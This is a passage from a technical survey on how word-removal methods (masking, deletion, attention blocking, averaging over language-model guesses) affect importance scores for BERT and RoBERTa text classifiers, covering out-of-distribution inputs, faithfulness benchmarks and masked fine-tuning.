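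Researchers disagree about whether replacing a word with the mask symbol gives a classifier an unfamiliar input. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the symbol out of their experiments. They considered it obviously unfamiliar because it never appears while a classifier trains for its task. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with [MASK] and states that this removes the word's meaning without creating an out-of-distribution input. Neither view can hold for every model, because the symbol's meaning depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) can reasonably use [MASK] as a blank because its model learns to predict masked tokens throughout training. The case is less clear for a BERT classifier,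 which was trained with masks only during pretraining.

A zero vector may not be neutral, because zero is a point in the embedding space and real words may lie close to it. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) raises this objection to the padding token, whose embedding is untrained, and so prefers [MASK]. Papers also use "zero" to mean different things. Hase and colleagues insert a vector of zeros, whereas Kim and colleagues insert token number zero in BERT's vocabulary, which is the padding token.

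Blocked attention changes the network's calculation and leaves the text alone. If αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, and mⱼ is 0 for removed tokens and 1 for the rest, the new weight is

αⱼ′ = mⱼ αⱼ / Σₖ mₖ αₖ

Suppose the attention weights at "plot" are 0.5 on "thin", 0.3 on "is" and 0.2 on "plot". Blocking "thin" changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Hase and colleagues note in the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* that blocking differs from deletion only in keeping the remaining words at their original positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) favors blocking because deletion shifts those positions and requires splitting the text into tokens again.

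### Which replacement costs the least accuracy

Hase and colleagues compared five of these methods, but not the unknown-word symbol. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and classifying sentences from film reviews (SST-2). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. The choice of tokens did not depend on the replacement method.

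The mask symbol and blocked attention cost the least accuracy. The better of the two beat the next-best method by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, the largest leads were 5.48 and 4.72 points. The zero vector did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol with BERT on SST-2, and averaging was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the mask symbol or blocked attention for classifiers with standard fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning on incomplete texts as well removes most of the differences.)

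All five methods remove the same tokens, so the comparison uses differences in accuracy as a proxy for how unfamiliar each resulting input is to the classifier. This assumes that the methods also leave the classifier with the same information, which is doubtful.

With RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, although the two inputs differ only in their position numbers. After deletion, the remaining words have consecutive positions, as in ordinary text, while blocked attention leaves gaps in the numbering that RoBERTa never encountered in fine-tuning. Deletion probably does worse, despite its more familiar numbering, because the gaps carry information. If a classifier receives "not" and "good" from positions 2 and 9, it can tell that they were far apart, whereas deletion may put them side by side as "not good".

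Averaging, by contrast, can lead to errors even when its inputs are familiar. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) gives the example "The movie was great". With "great" masked, a language model may well suggest "bad". A classifier that labels "The movie was bad" as negative is correct, but the experiment counts an error because the original label was positive.

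The comparison was also uneven. For four of the methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of tokens per text and took a majority vote among the ten predictions, according to the supplement. Averaging was over ten times slower, so they drew only one set for it. If the prediction for each altered copy of a two-class text were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a vote among ten would be right about 90% of the time. Predictions for copies of the same text tend to be wrong together, so voting helps less in practice, but it could still explain a good part of a 10-point gap. The language model also had to guess up to 80% of the tokens, far more than in its pretraining. Kim and colleagues stopped at 20% in their own tests for this reason.

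Accuracy can also hide a systematic effect. Take 100 reviews, half of them positive, and a classifier that gets them all right when they are complete. With one replacement method it gets 40 positive and 40 negative reviews right. With another, it gets all 50 positive reviews right but only 30 negative ones. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, but the second method pushes the classifier towards "positive". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure such shifts with

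bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of complete inputs that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of altered inputs. The bias is 0 for the first method and about 0.08 for the second, which assigns 70 reviews to "positive". This measure has its own blind spot, since it gives the first method a perfect score despite 20 wrong predictions. In their experiments on medical images, questions and tables, changing the replacement method had inconsistent effects on the bias.

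A more direct approach is to test whether the altered text is unusual for the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does this for next-word models. For one of them, the test often classifies texts altered by placeholders, deletion or blocked attention as out-of-distribution.

### Averaging over likely words

The argument for averaging is that every altered text should be one that somebody might have written. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly classifies "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and flips the label, so almost every word seems important. In a negative review, the label stays negative whichever word is deleted,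 so no word seems important. In both cases the scores reflect how the classifier treats ungrammatical text.

Kim and colleagues found a milder case in a real classifier. It classified "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a confidence of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the confidence to 0.890, as if the comma were important evidence.

Both papers ask a masked language model which words could fill the gap, and weight the classifier's output for each word w by its probability:

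f(x without word i) ≈ Σ_w p(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w in place i)

Here f is the classifier's probability for the class to be explained. Harbecke and Alt subtract this average from f(x). Kim and colleagues, who call the method input marginalization, compare log-odds instead:

score = log₂ [f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂ [a / (1 − a)]

where a is the average. The next table applies the method to "superb" in the film review, with invented figures.

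| Word in place of "superb" | Probability from the language model | Classifier's "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| awful | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.755, so "superb" scores 0.92 − 0.755 = 0.165, or 1.90 in log-odds. With the mask symbol, the difference in probability was 0.57. Harbecke and Alt also compute the standard deviation of the outputs, here 0.29, to measure how much the prediction depends on that position, regardless of which word was originally there.

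Averaging over BERT's full vocabulary takes more than 30,000 classifier runs per position. Kim and colleagues kept only words with a probability above 0.00001, which left an average of 791 per position, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation.

Kim and colleagues compared averaging with the padding token on film-review sentences. Words that people had labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding. The ten highest-scoring tokens included 72% of the words labelled positive with averaging and 64% with padding. These results mainly concern plausibility. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-scoring tokens one by one with words drawn from BERT's predictions, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A smaller area means confidence fell faster. The area was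 0.497 for averaging, 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for padding.

The scores also depend on the language model that fills the gaps, even when the classifier stays the same. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and used it to fill the gaps, the score of "film" in their example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable, probably rightly.

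Harbecke and Alt give an example in which the methods disagree. RoBERTa correctly classified "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. The words sampled in place of "forced" included "cold", which left the probability of "negative" at 1, and "warm", which lowered it to 0.0007. Averaging therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and the other existing methods they compared did not. Both results are defensible. Deletion shows that the classifier had enough evidence without "forced", and averaging shows that many other words in its place would have changed the classification. But much of the averaged score comes from "warm" and "beautiful", which are not in the review.

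Across whole datasets, averaged scores correlated with deletion scores at 0.60 on sentence pairs and 0.52 on film reviews, but at only 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The low figure makes sense because deletion often creates the errors that this classifier is meant to detect. Harbecke and Alt do not claim that disagreement proves their method better, and they concede that a language model can produce fluent text that makes no sense for the task, and sometimes ungrammatical text.

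### When the language model restores the word

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that averaging often fails to remove the word. Let p be the language model's probability for the original word, and g the average output over all other words, weighted by their probabilities. Then

f(x) − average = f(x) − [p f(x) + (1 − p) g] = (1 − p)(f(x) − g)

With this method, a word's score can never exceed 1 − p, where p is the probability BERT gives the word in its place, however much the classifier relied on it. For example, one film review calls a small movie "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so its score cannot exceed about 0.02, although people marked the word as important.

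BERT's first guess was the removed word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in longer reading-comprehension texts. When the guess was right, its average probability was between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that predictable words always score near zero. This is true for differences in probability, but not always for log-odds, which both they and Kim and colleagues use. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.999 with the original word and 0.5 with any other, and BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.98. The log-odds score is still about 3.5, compared with 10 if the average excluded the original word.

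Near-synonyms have a similar effect. In the invented table, the language model restores "superb" only 5% of the time, but "great" and "good" together account for 70% of the weight and keep the prediction positive. Excluding "superb" from the average raises the word's score only from 0.165 to 0.174. For a highly predictable word such as "stepping", excluding it leaves only unlikely words, which brings back the unnatural text that averaging was supposed to avoid.

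Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the information that a word adds to its context. On that reading, a low score for "stepping" is correct, because the context already implies the word. But the score would mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier used, since a classifier can rely heavily on a word that readers could guess from the context.

### Does averaging give better highlights?

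Pham and colleagues reproduced the main result of Kim and colleagues and added plain deletion to the comparison. They also ran a second version of the test that deletes the top-scoring tokens instead of replacing them with BERT's first guess. The table shows the area under the confidence curve for BERT classifiers (lower is better), with a column for each replacement method used to score the tokens.

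| Data and test | Averaging | Padding | Unknown-word symbol | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT's guess | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT's guess | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, deletion | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Averaging does better than deletion when the test replaces words with BERT's guesses, but worse when the test deletes them. Each test favours scores computed with the same kind of replacement it uses, so the original result is weak evidence for averaging. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics can be biased in the same way.

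*ICE* illustrates the problem by highlighting "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". If the test deletes the other words, this highlight preserves the prediction better than 92% of random highlights of the same length. If the test replaces them with words from other texts, the figure is 68%. In experiments on next-word models, the two tests differed by up to 44 percentage points. *ICE* recommends reporting results for at least two replacement methods and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

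To avoid the bias, Pham and colleagues removed the top-scoring tokens from all the film-review sentences, trained five new classifiers on what remained, and measured their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the removed tokens included more of the useful words. With 10% of tokens removed, accuracy was 74.6% for deletion scores, 76.2% for averaged scores and 89.2% for random tokens. The difference between deletion and averaging was significant (p = 0.037), but it was not significant at 20% or 30%, or at any percentage when BERT's predictions replaced the removed tokens.

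They also gave the classifier's last layer random weights, which should change any score that describes the classifier. On film reviews, 71% of deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of averaged scores. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the averaged scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three such changes. Deletion scores also overlapped more with human highlights on all three datasets, but that is evidence that the scores are plausible to people rather than that they describe the classifier.

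Pham and colleagues think averaging brings no benefit here because deleting one word does little harm. Deleting a word lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on reading comprehension. But accuracy is a coarse measure of this harm too. Replacing a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." left the label unchanged but lowered the classifier's confidence by almost nine points, which is enough to give the comma a misleading score.

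The results differ when many words are removed at once, as in LIME's altered copies, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's first guesses and recomputed the LIME scores. In the retraining test with the top 30% of tokens deleted, accuracy fell to 70.8% with the new scores, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. The new scores also did better when 10% or 20% of tokens were deleted, although they agreed slightly less with human highlights.

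Accuracy may be a poor basis for choosing a replacement method. In the experiment by Hase and colleagues, filling gaps with a language model reduced accuracy the most, but in LIME it produced better word rankings. The two procedures differ, since one averages over sampled words and the other uses only the first guess. Even so, a replacement that makes a classifier less accurate on altered texts can apparently still help find the words that matter.

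## Why unfamiliar inputs can spoil an explanation

A classifier outputs a probability for any string of tokens, including strings that nobody would write. Training gives reason to trust that probability only when the text resembles the training texts. Any other text is an out-of-distribution input. Methods that remove words create hundreds of such inputs, and researchers have objected for two reasons. First, when performance falls, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing words or the strangeness of the text. Second, the resulting highlight partly reflects accidents of training, while people take it to show what the classifier learnt.

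### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration for text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recomputes the importance scores, and repeats while the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

One system tested with input reduction answered questions about a paragraph. In one example, the paragraph said that Nikola Tesla received money from John Jacob Astor for a lighting system but spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The system still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. As a highlight of the question, "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better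 than the complete question's score.

The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. In a task about pairs of sentences, where only the second sentence was shortened, that sentence averaged 1.5 words after reduction. People who saw the original questions about paragraphs scored 80.6 out of 100, and those who saw the reduced ones scored 31.7. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced question beside one with randomly deleted words, they did not clearly prefer either version.

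Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards confident answers to complete questions but never requires low confidence on fragments. To test this, they trained the systems further to make uncertain predictions on reduced inputs. The reduced questions then averaged 5.0 words, and performance on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0. The systems could therefore do their task without being confident about fragments.

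However, some of this behaviour does reflect how the system handles complete questions. In another example, the paragraph names the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question asked is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, although nobody can choose between the two places without it. As words were removed, the system's confidence stayed around 0.9 until the question was "Where did practice Super?", then fell by about half when "Where" was removed. The system presumably picked a suitable place from the paragraph, which was never shortened, and made little use of the team's name. Feng and colleagues attribute the low score for "Broncos" to a failure of the model, not of the method that revealed it.

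Later work on images also suggests that odd highlights shouldn't be dismissed too quickly. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found image classifiers that remained confident with 95% of a picture masked. They also found that a network could learn from border pixels alone and then classify new pictures from their border pixels. Those pixels must contain real information about the label, even if they look meaningless to a person.

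### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

The classic statement of the ambiguity also comes from an image study, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. A network with 76.7% accuracy on complete pictures dropped to 0.5% on the altered ones, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The lost information therefore cannot explain most of the fall. The first network had not been trained on such pictures, and Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if a model has learnt to treat it that way.

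If masking "superb" in a film review makes the classifier's confidence drop sharply, the classifier may have relied on that word, or the masked review may be unlike the text it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the network after each removal, so that it was familiar with inputs that had parts missing.

Hase and colleagues do not think this objection is strong enough. They reply that the cause of the fall is clear for a fixed classifier, because replacing the word was the only change. The classifier might have given a different output if its training had included masked texts, but then it would have been a different classifier.

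An experiment in Hooker and colleagues' paper supports this reply. They generated examples of sixteen numbers each, of which four contained a weak signal plus shared noise and twelve contained only noise. They then removed the twelve noise-only numbers first, which is the worst possible order for finding the signal. The original linear model's accuracy still fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers began removing the four signal numbers. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gives a bad ranking a good score.

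The original model had a good use for the noise, though. A smaller case shows how. Suppose the input is

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

and the model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. On its own, x₂ reveals nothing about the signal. But if we replace x₂ with its average of zero, the model outputs signal + noise, which is nearly useless when the noise is large. The model really does depend on x₂. In the full experiment, retrained models could manage without the twelve noise numbers because the other four mix signal and noise in different proportions, which is enough to cancel the noise. Retraining thus shows which numbers are needed to predict the label, and the fall without retraining shows which numbers the original model needed.

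The reply establishes only that replacing "superb" with [MASK] caused the drop, not how much came from removing the word and how much from adding the symbol. Averaging over likely replacement words gave "superb" a much lower score for the same classifier, but someone who reads "superb: 0.57" will probably attribute the whole 0.57 to the word.

### What people take a highlight to show

Hase and colleagues base their own objection on this kind of misreading. They extend what Jacovi and Goldberg had written about misaligned explanations. The argument runs as follows:

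1. People expect a highlight to show how the classifier has learnt to treat words as evidence for or against a decision.
2. They therefore expect the training data and the training procedure to shape it, but not the random numbers from which training started or the developer's choice of settings.
3. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on those random numbers and settings, because the classifier had no data there to learn from.
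4. Highlights found by masking are calculated from outputs on such inputs.
5. So these highlights convey something other than what people take them to convey.

Hase and colleagues call such highlights "socially misaligned", and they apply the same argument to sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

The claim about expectations is psychological, and they offer it as a suggestion. By "people" they mean those who have heard the standard description of highlights as marking the words "important" to a decision, and they grant that groups of users will differ. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that expectations depend heavily on the task and the use. A developer choosing between two trained copies of a classifier may well want to see the effects of the random start.

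Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT classifier trained on a dictionary of single words, each labelled positive or negative. To explain its output for "superb", one masks the word, which leaves [MASK] as the whole input. The same happens with every other word, so every explanation compares the classifier's output with the same number, f([MASK]), which no training example directly influenced.

The next table shows this for two training runs, using invented figures. The two classifiers give the same output for every word in the dictionary. They differ only in the probability they assign to "positive" for [MASK], which is 0.30 in run A and 0.85 in run B.

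| Word | Prediction and confidence | Importance score, run A | Importance score, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive, 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| good | positive, 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| dull | negative, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| awful | negative, 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In run A, praise seems to matter far more than criticism, and in run B the reverse seems true. In run B, "good" even seems to count against the verdict "positive", although it is the only word in the input. No test on the dictionary's words could reveal this difference. If 60% of those words were positive, a sensible output for an unknown word would be about 0.60, and scores measured from that value would show how far each word moves the classifier from its starting guess. Standard fine-tuning doesn't train the classifier to give that output, so Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in training.

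The example is deliberately extreme. Masking one word of a nine-word review leaves eight words that still constrain the output. Pretraining also gave [MASK] some meaning, so f([MASK]) need not be arbitrary in a BERT classifier. Hase and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the fine-tuning data, even if the model saw similar inputs in pretraining. By that definition every masked text is out-of-distribution, but only experiments can establish how erratic the outputs are.

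In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that shared the same pretrained network, data and settings, and differed only in the random starting values of the added classification layers. The classifiers in each pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions. For the texts where they agreed, the researchers compared the top quarter of the tokens in each classifier's ranking. They also compared a trained classifier with one whose added layers still had random values. The table gives the overlap, meaning the shared tokens as a percentage of all tokens in either highlight, averaged over four datasets and four pretrained networks. Random highlights of this length would overlap by about 14%.

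| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SHAP, like LIME, runs the classifier on many copies of the text with tokens hidden. Its highlights changed noticeably when the classifier was trained from a different random start, as we would expect if unfamiliar inputs spoil explanations. But the plain gradient uses only the original text, and its highlights changed about as much, so hidden tokens are probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Zafar and colleagues suggest unfamiliar inputs and repeated evidence as possible causes. Two classifiers may also have learnt to rely on different words, in which case different highlights would be correct.

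The last column is a problem for critics of masking. A highlight that shows what a classifier learnt should look very different before and after training. SHAP comes closest to this, while the gradient's highlights overlap as much with those of an untrained classifier as with those of a second trained one. A method that avoids altered texts can therefore still produce highlights that don't reflect learning.

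An experiment that changed the training data supports the argument more directly. When Hase and colleagues added incomplete texts to BERT's fine-tuning data, the comprehensiveness of highlights found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on yes-or-no questions. They think the classifier's confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the altered texts are unfamiliar. Training on incomplete texts may also have taught the classifier to use more of the evidence in each passage, which would lower the score.

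Unfamiliar inputs can also produce wrong scores. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives an artificial example in which a model detects outliers and five known features make one input an outlier. (The "data manifold" is the region that realistic inputs occupy.) The paper computes each feature's score by adding features in different orders and filling the gaps with values from elsewhere. These mixtures are often outliers themselves, so the model reacts to the filled-in values, and the five features frequently fail to get the five highest scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a simpler example. If an image classifier tends to output "dog" for any picture with many black pixels, blacking out parts of a dog will give misleading scores.

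One response is to make the requirement part of the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this with two conditions, "agreement" and "validity". Agreement means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input. Validity means that the model's training covered alterations of that kind. By this definition, a score for "superb" that correctly predicts the effect of replacing the word with [MASK] would still be unfaithful for a classifier with standard fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues' version seems more useful to me as a diagnosis, because in it such a score is accurate about the classifier and the error is in how people read the score.

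### Two classifiers for toxic comments

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied how much the response to masking varies between ordinary classifiers. Using existing BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks, they ranked each text's tokens by integrated gradients, then replaced them one at a time, most important first, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of tokens replaced by that point, and a text whose class never changes counts as fully replaced.

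| Task | F1 score: BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT / RoBERTa | Class never changed: BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1% / 45.5% | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4% / 11.8% | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Toxic comments on news sites | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3% / 5.0% | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Tweets about climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8% / 72.2% | 5.5% / 14.0% |

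BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments almost equally well, but replacing tokens never changed BERT's class for 9% of the texts and RoBERTa's for 86%. Crothers and colleagues mention earlier work that took RoBERTa's lower scores as a sign that it might be less interpretable than BERT. Their own results for news-site comments make that doubtful, because BERT's class hardly ever changed there either.

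When RoBERTa's class changed on the Wikipedia comments, it must have done so after about 16% of the tokens were removed on average, since the unchanged texts account for nearly all of the rest. For BERT the figure is about 67%. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless. RoBERTa's few changes may well be toxic comments that it labelled harmless once the insults were gone. BERT changed its label too often for that to explain most of the changes, so most were probably harmless comments that it labelled toxic after two thirds of their words were removed.

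If so, the gap between the classifiers has the same cause as the gap between runs A and B. Every text ends up as a row of identical symbols, and each classifier must assign that row to a class without having been trained on any such rows. With two classes, a text can keep its prediction to the end only if its original prediction was the class the classifier assigns to that row.

These experiments used the unknown-word symbol, not [MASK]. The unknown-word symbol is rare in BERT's input and almost never occurs in RoBERTa's, because RoBERTa's vocabulary can spell out any text. The results are therefore good evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but they do not show that [MASK], which appeared constantly in both models' pretraining, would cause the same gap.

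A film review from the study shows the effect step by step. The columns give the probability of "positive" after the missing words are replaced or deleted.

| Words still visible | Others replaced | Others deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| The images and solemn words | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| The and solemn words | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| The and words | 71.7% | 88.0% |
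| and words | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| words | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The ranking seems sensible, since "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" come first and replacing them lowers the confidence to its minimum. Replacing "The" and "and" as well then raises it by 23 points, although neither word is negative. Highlighting the top three words gives a comprehensiveness of 0.27, but highlighting the top five gives only 0.04. Because the class never changes, the ranking counts as a complete failure under the fidelity score.

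For each text, Crothers and colleagues also averaged the tokens' lists of numbers in the network's second-last layer, then averaged these results across each dataset to find its centre. They measured how far texts drifted from the centre as more tokens were replaced, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In every dataset and with both networks, the texts moved away from the centre and became more alike. Film reviews averaged 12 tokens, and replacing two put them well outside the region of complete reviews on a two-dimensional map. Toxic comments averaged 97 tokens, so two replacements made little difference, but changing the class a network assigned them usually took many more replacements.

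RoBERTa's lists for the Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's, which may explain why its predicted class so rarely changed. But the analysis doesn't show that the outputs are arbitrary. A text that loses most of its words also loses most of its meaning, so a good network should represent it differently. Showing that the distance itself causes errors would require texts that are equally uninformative but familiar to the network.

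Drift towards one class also happens outside text. Sridhar and colleagues show that a brain-scan classifier switches its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when they mask regions away from the tumour, even though the tumour is still visible. They regard this as a superficial distortion of the outputs rather than a flaw in what the network has learnt.

### Should the prediction change at all?

Measures like fidelity give a classifier a higher score if its prediction changes when important words are deleted. This makes sense for film reviews, since a review without its words of praise may no longer be positive. But deleting words from a polite comment won't turn it into an insult, so RoBERTa's steady output on harmless comments is arguably correct, even though it results in a low fidelity score.

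This problem affects highlights as well as scores. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a class can be the default that a model outputs when it finds no sign of the others. If a model classifies a comment as harmless because the comment contains no insults, highlighting words in it can't show the reason.

When masking changes the prediction, the altered text can resemble an adversarial example, an input modified slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Crothers and colleagues give a news item about Venezuela preparing for a "recall vote" on its president, which a BERT classifier correctly labels as world news. An attack program replaced "vote" with "election", and the label became business news. Replacing "vote" with the unknown-word symbol had the same effect. The item is about world news in all three versions, so a high fidelity score here reflects a weakness in the classifier.

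One can check a masked result by replacing the same word with an ordinary one that fits the sentence. In the example, replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label just as the symbol did, so the classifier's dependence on "vote" is unlikely to be an artefact of the symbol. Highlighting "vote" would therefore give a developer useful information about a fragile decision.

Attacks also affect fidelity scores for reasons that have little to do with the quality of explanations. On Wikipedia comments that attack programs had successfully altered, BERT's fidelity was between 70% and 79%, compared with 30% on ordinary comments. The attacks make the decision depend on a few altered words, so masking those words quickly restores the original class. Training on attacked texts had no consistent effect. For BERT on news-site comments, it raised fidelity on ordinary texts from 10% to between 32% and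 81%, depending on the attack, while on film reviews it hardly changed the score. Crothers and colleagues suggest calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking". They advise against using it to compare different models, but still consider it useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

Strange inputs do seem appropriate for testing robustness. Someone responsible for a deployed classifier may want to know how it behaves on any text it could receive, including truncated messages and deliberate nonsense. For that person, a confident answer to "did" is a valuable discovery, and retraining the classifier before testing it would hide the fault. But people read a highlight on a complete review as the reason for the decision on that review. If the score depends on how the classifier handles a row of symbols, it can be accurate about the deployed classifier and still explain that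 decision poorly.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are also open to manipulation because masked texts differ from complete ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can score much better on both measures by treating masked and complete texts differently, even though its predictions and highlights for complete texts stay the same. A developer who compares two models by these scores could then prefer one whose explanations are no better.

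## Training classifiers to expect masked inputs

Masked texts are a problem because standard fine-tuning doesn't include any. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues therefore add texts with randomly hidden words to the fine-tuning data. The classifier learns how to respond to hidden words, and developers can test highlights on the classifier they will deploy, which they can't do if they retrain it after each removal.

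### How much masking RoBERTa has seen

BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on masked text, but usually with only 12% to 15% of tokens masked, whereas tests of faithfulness may mask every token. They were also trained to predict the missing words rather than to classify text without them. Madsen and colleagues expect standard fine-tuning to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model had learnt about the mask token.

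One test masked every token in 16 datasets. A fully masked film review reveals nothing except its length, so a classifier should always choose the most common class. RoBERTa with standard fine-tuning did worse than this rule.

The likely reason is that the classifier gives nearly the same answer for every fully masked text, and that answer is sometimes the less common class. If 62% of the texts belong to class A, always answering A is right 62% of the time, while always answering B is right 38% of the time. Standard fine-tuning does not train the classifier to favour A when every word is masked. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the two classes are almost equally common, so any constant answer scores about 50% and the check shows very little.

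The baseline is also easy to reach on datasets that pair two texts, such as a passage and a question. Madsen and colleagues mask only the passage, so a good classifier could still use the question to beat a constant guess. Matching the baseline is a modest success, though scoring below it is a clear failure.

The forgetting seems incomplete. In some experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained only on complete texts but used masked texts to decide which stage of training to keep. The chosen classifiers often handled fully masked texts acceptably, so classifiers at some stages of ordinary fine-tuning probably retain more of what they learned in pretraining than at others.

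### Two training recipes

Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training, because an altered text shows what the classifier would have output if some words had been absent. For each batch of labelled texts, the program does the following:

1. For every text, choose 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% at random as the share of tokens to keep.
2. Pick that share of the tokens at random and remove the others with the chosen replacement method.
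3. Add the altered copy to the batch with its original label, which doubles the size of the batch.
4. Update the classifier's parameters on the doubled batch.

Madsen and colleagues call theirs masked fine-tuning:

1. Leave every other text in the batch complete.
2. For each remaining text, draw a masking rate r between 0% and 100%, with all rates equally likely.
3. Replace each token of that text with [MASK] with probability r.
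4. Update the parameters on the mixed batch, using the original labels.

They also use two copies of the validation texts, one complete and one randomly masked, to choose which model checkpoint to keep.

It matters that the rate varies. If r were always 50%, a text of 500 tokens would usually lose between 45% and 55% of them, and the classifier would hardly ever train on a lightly or heavily masked text. With a random rate, the chance of masking exactly k of n tokens is

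C(n, k) ∫₀¹ rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr = 1 / (n + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. The result does not depend on k, so all numbers of masks from 0 to n are equally likely. *Explaining by Removing* draws the number of hidden features uniformly for the same reason.

Counterfactual training uses only four mask sizes and always removes at least half of the text. This matches sufficiency, which keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens. It matches less closely with comprehensiveness, which removes 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, and with leave-one-out, which removes a single token. Texts with only a few tokens removed fall between the complete texts and the half-masked ones in the training data.

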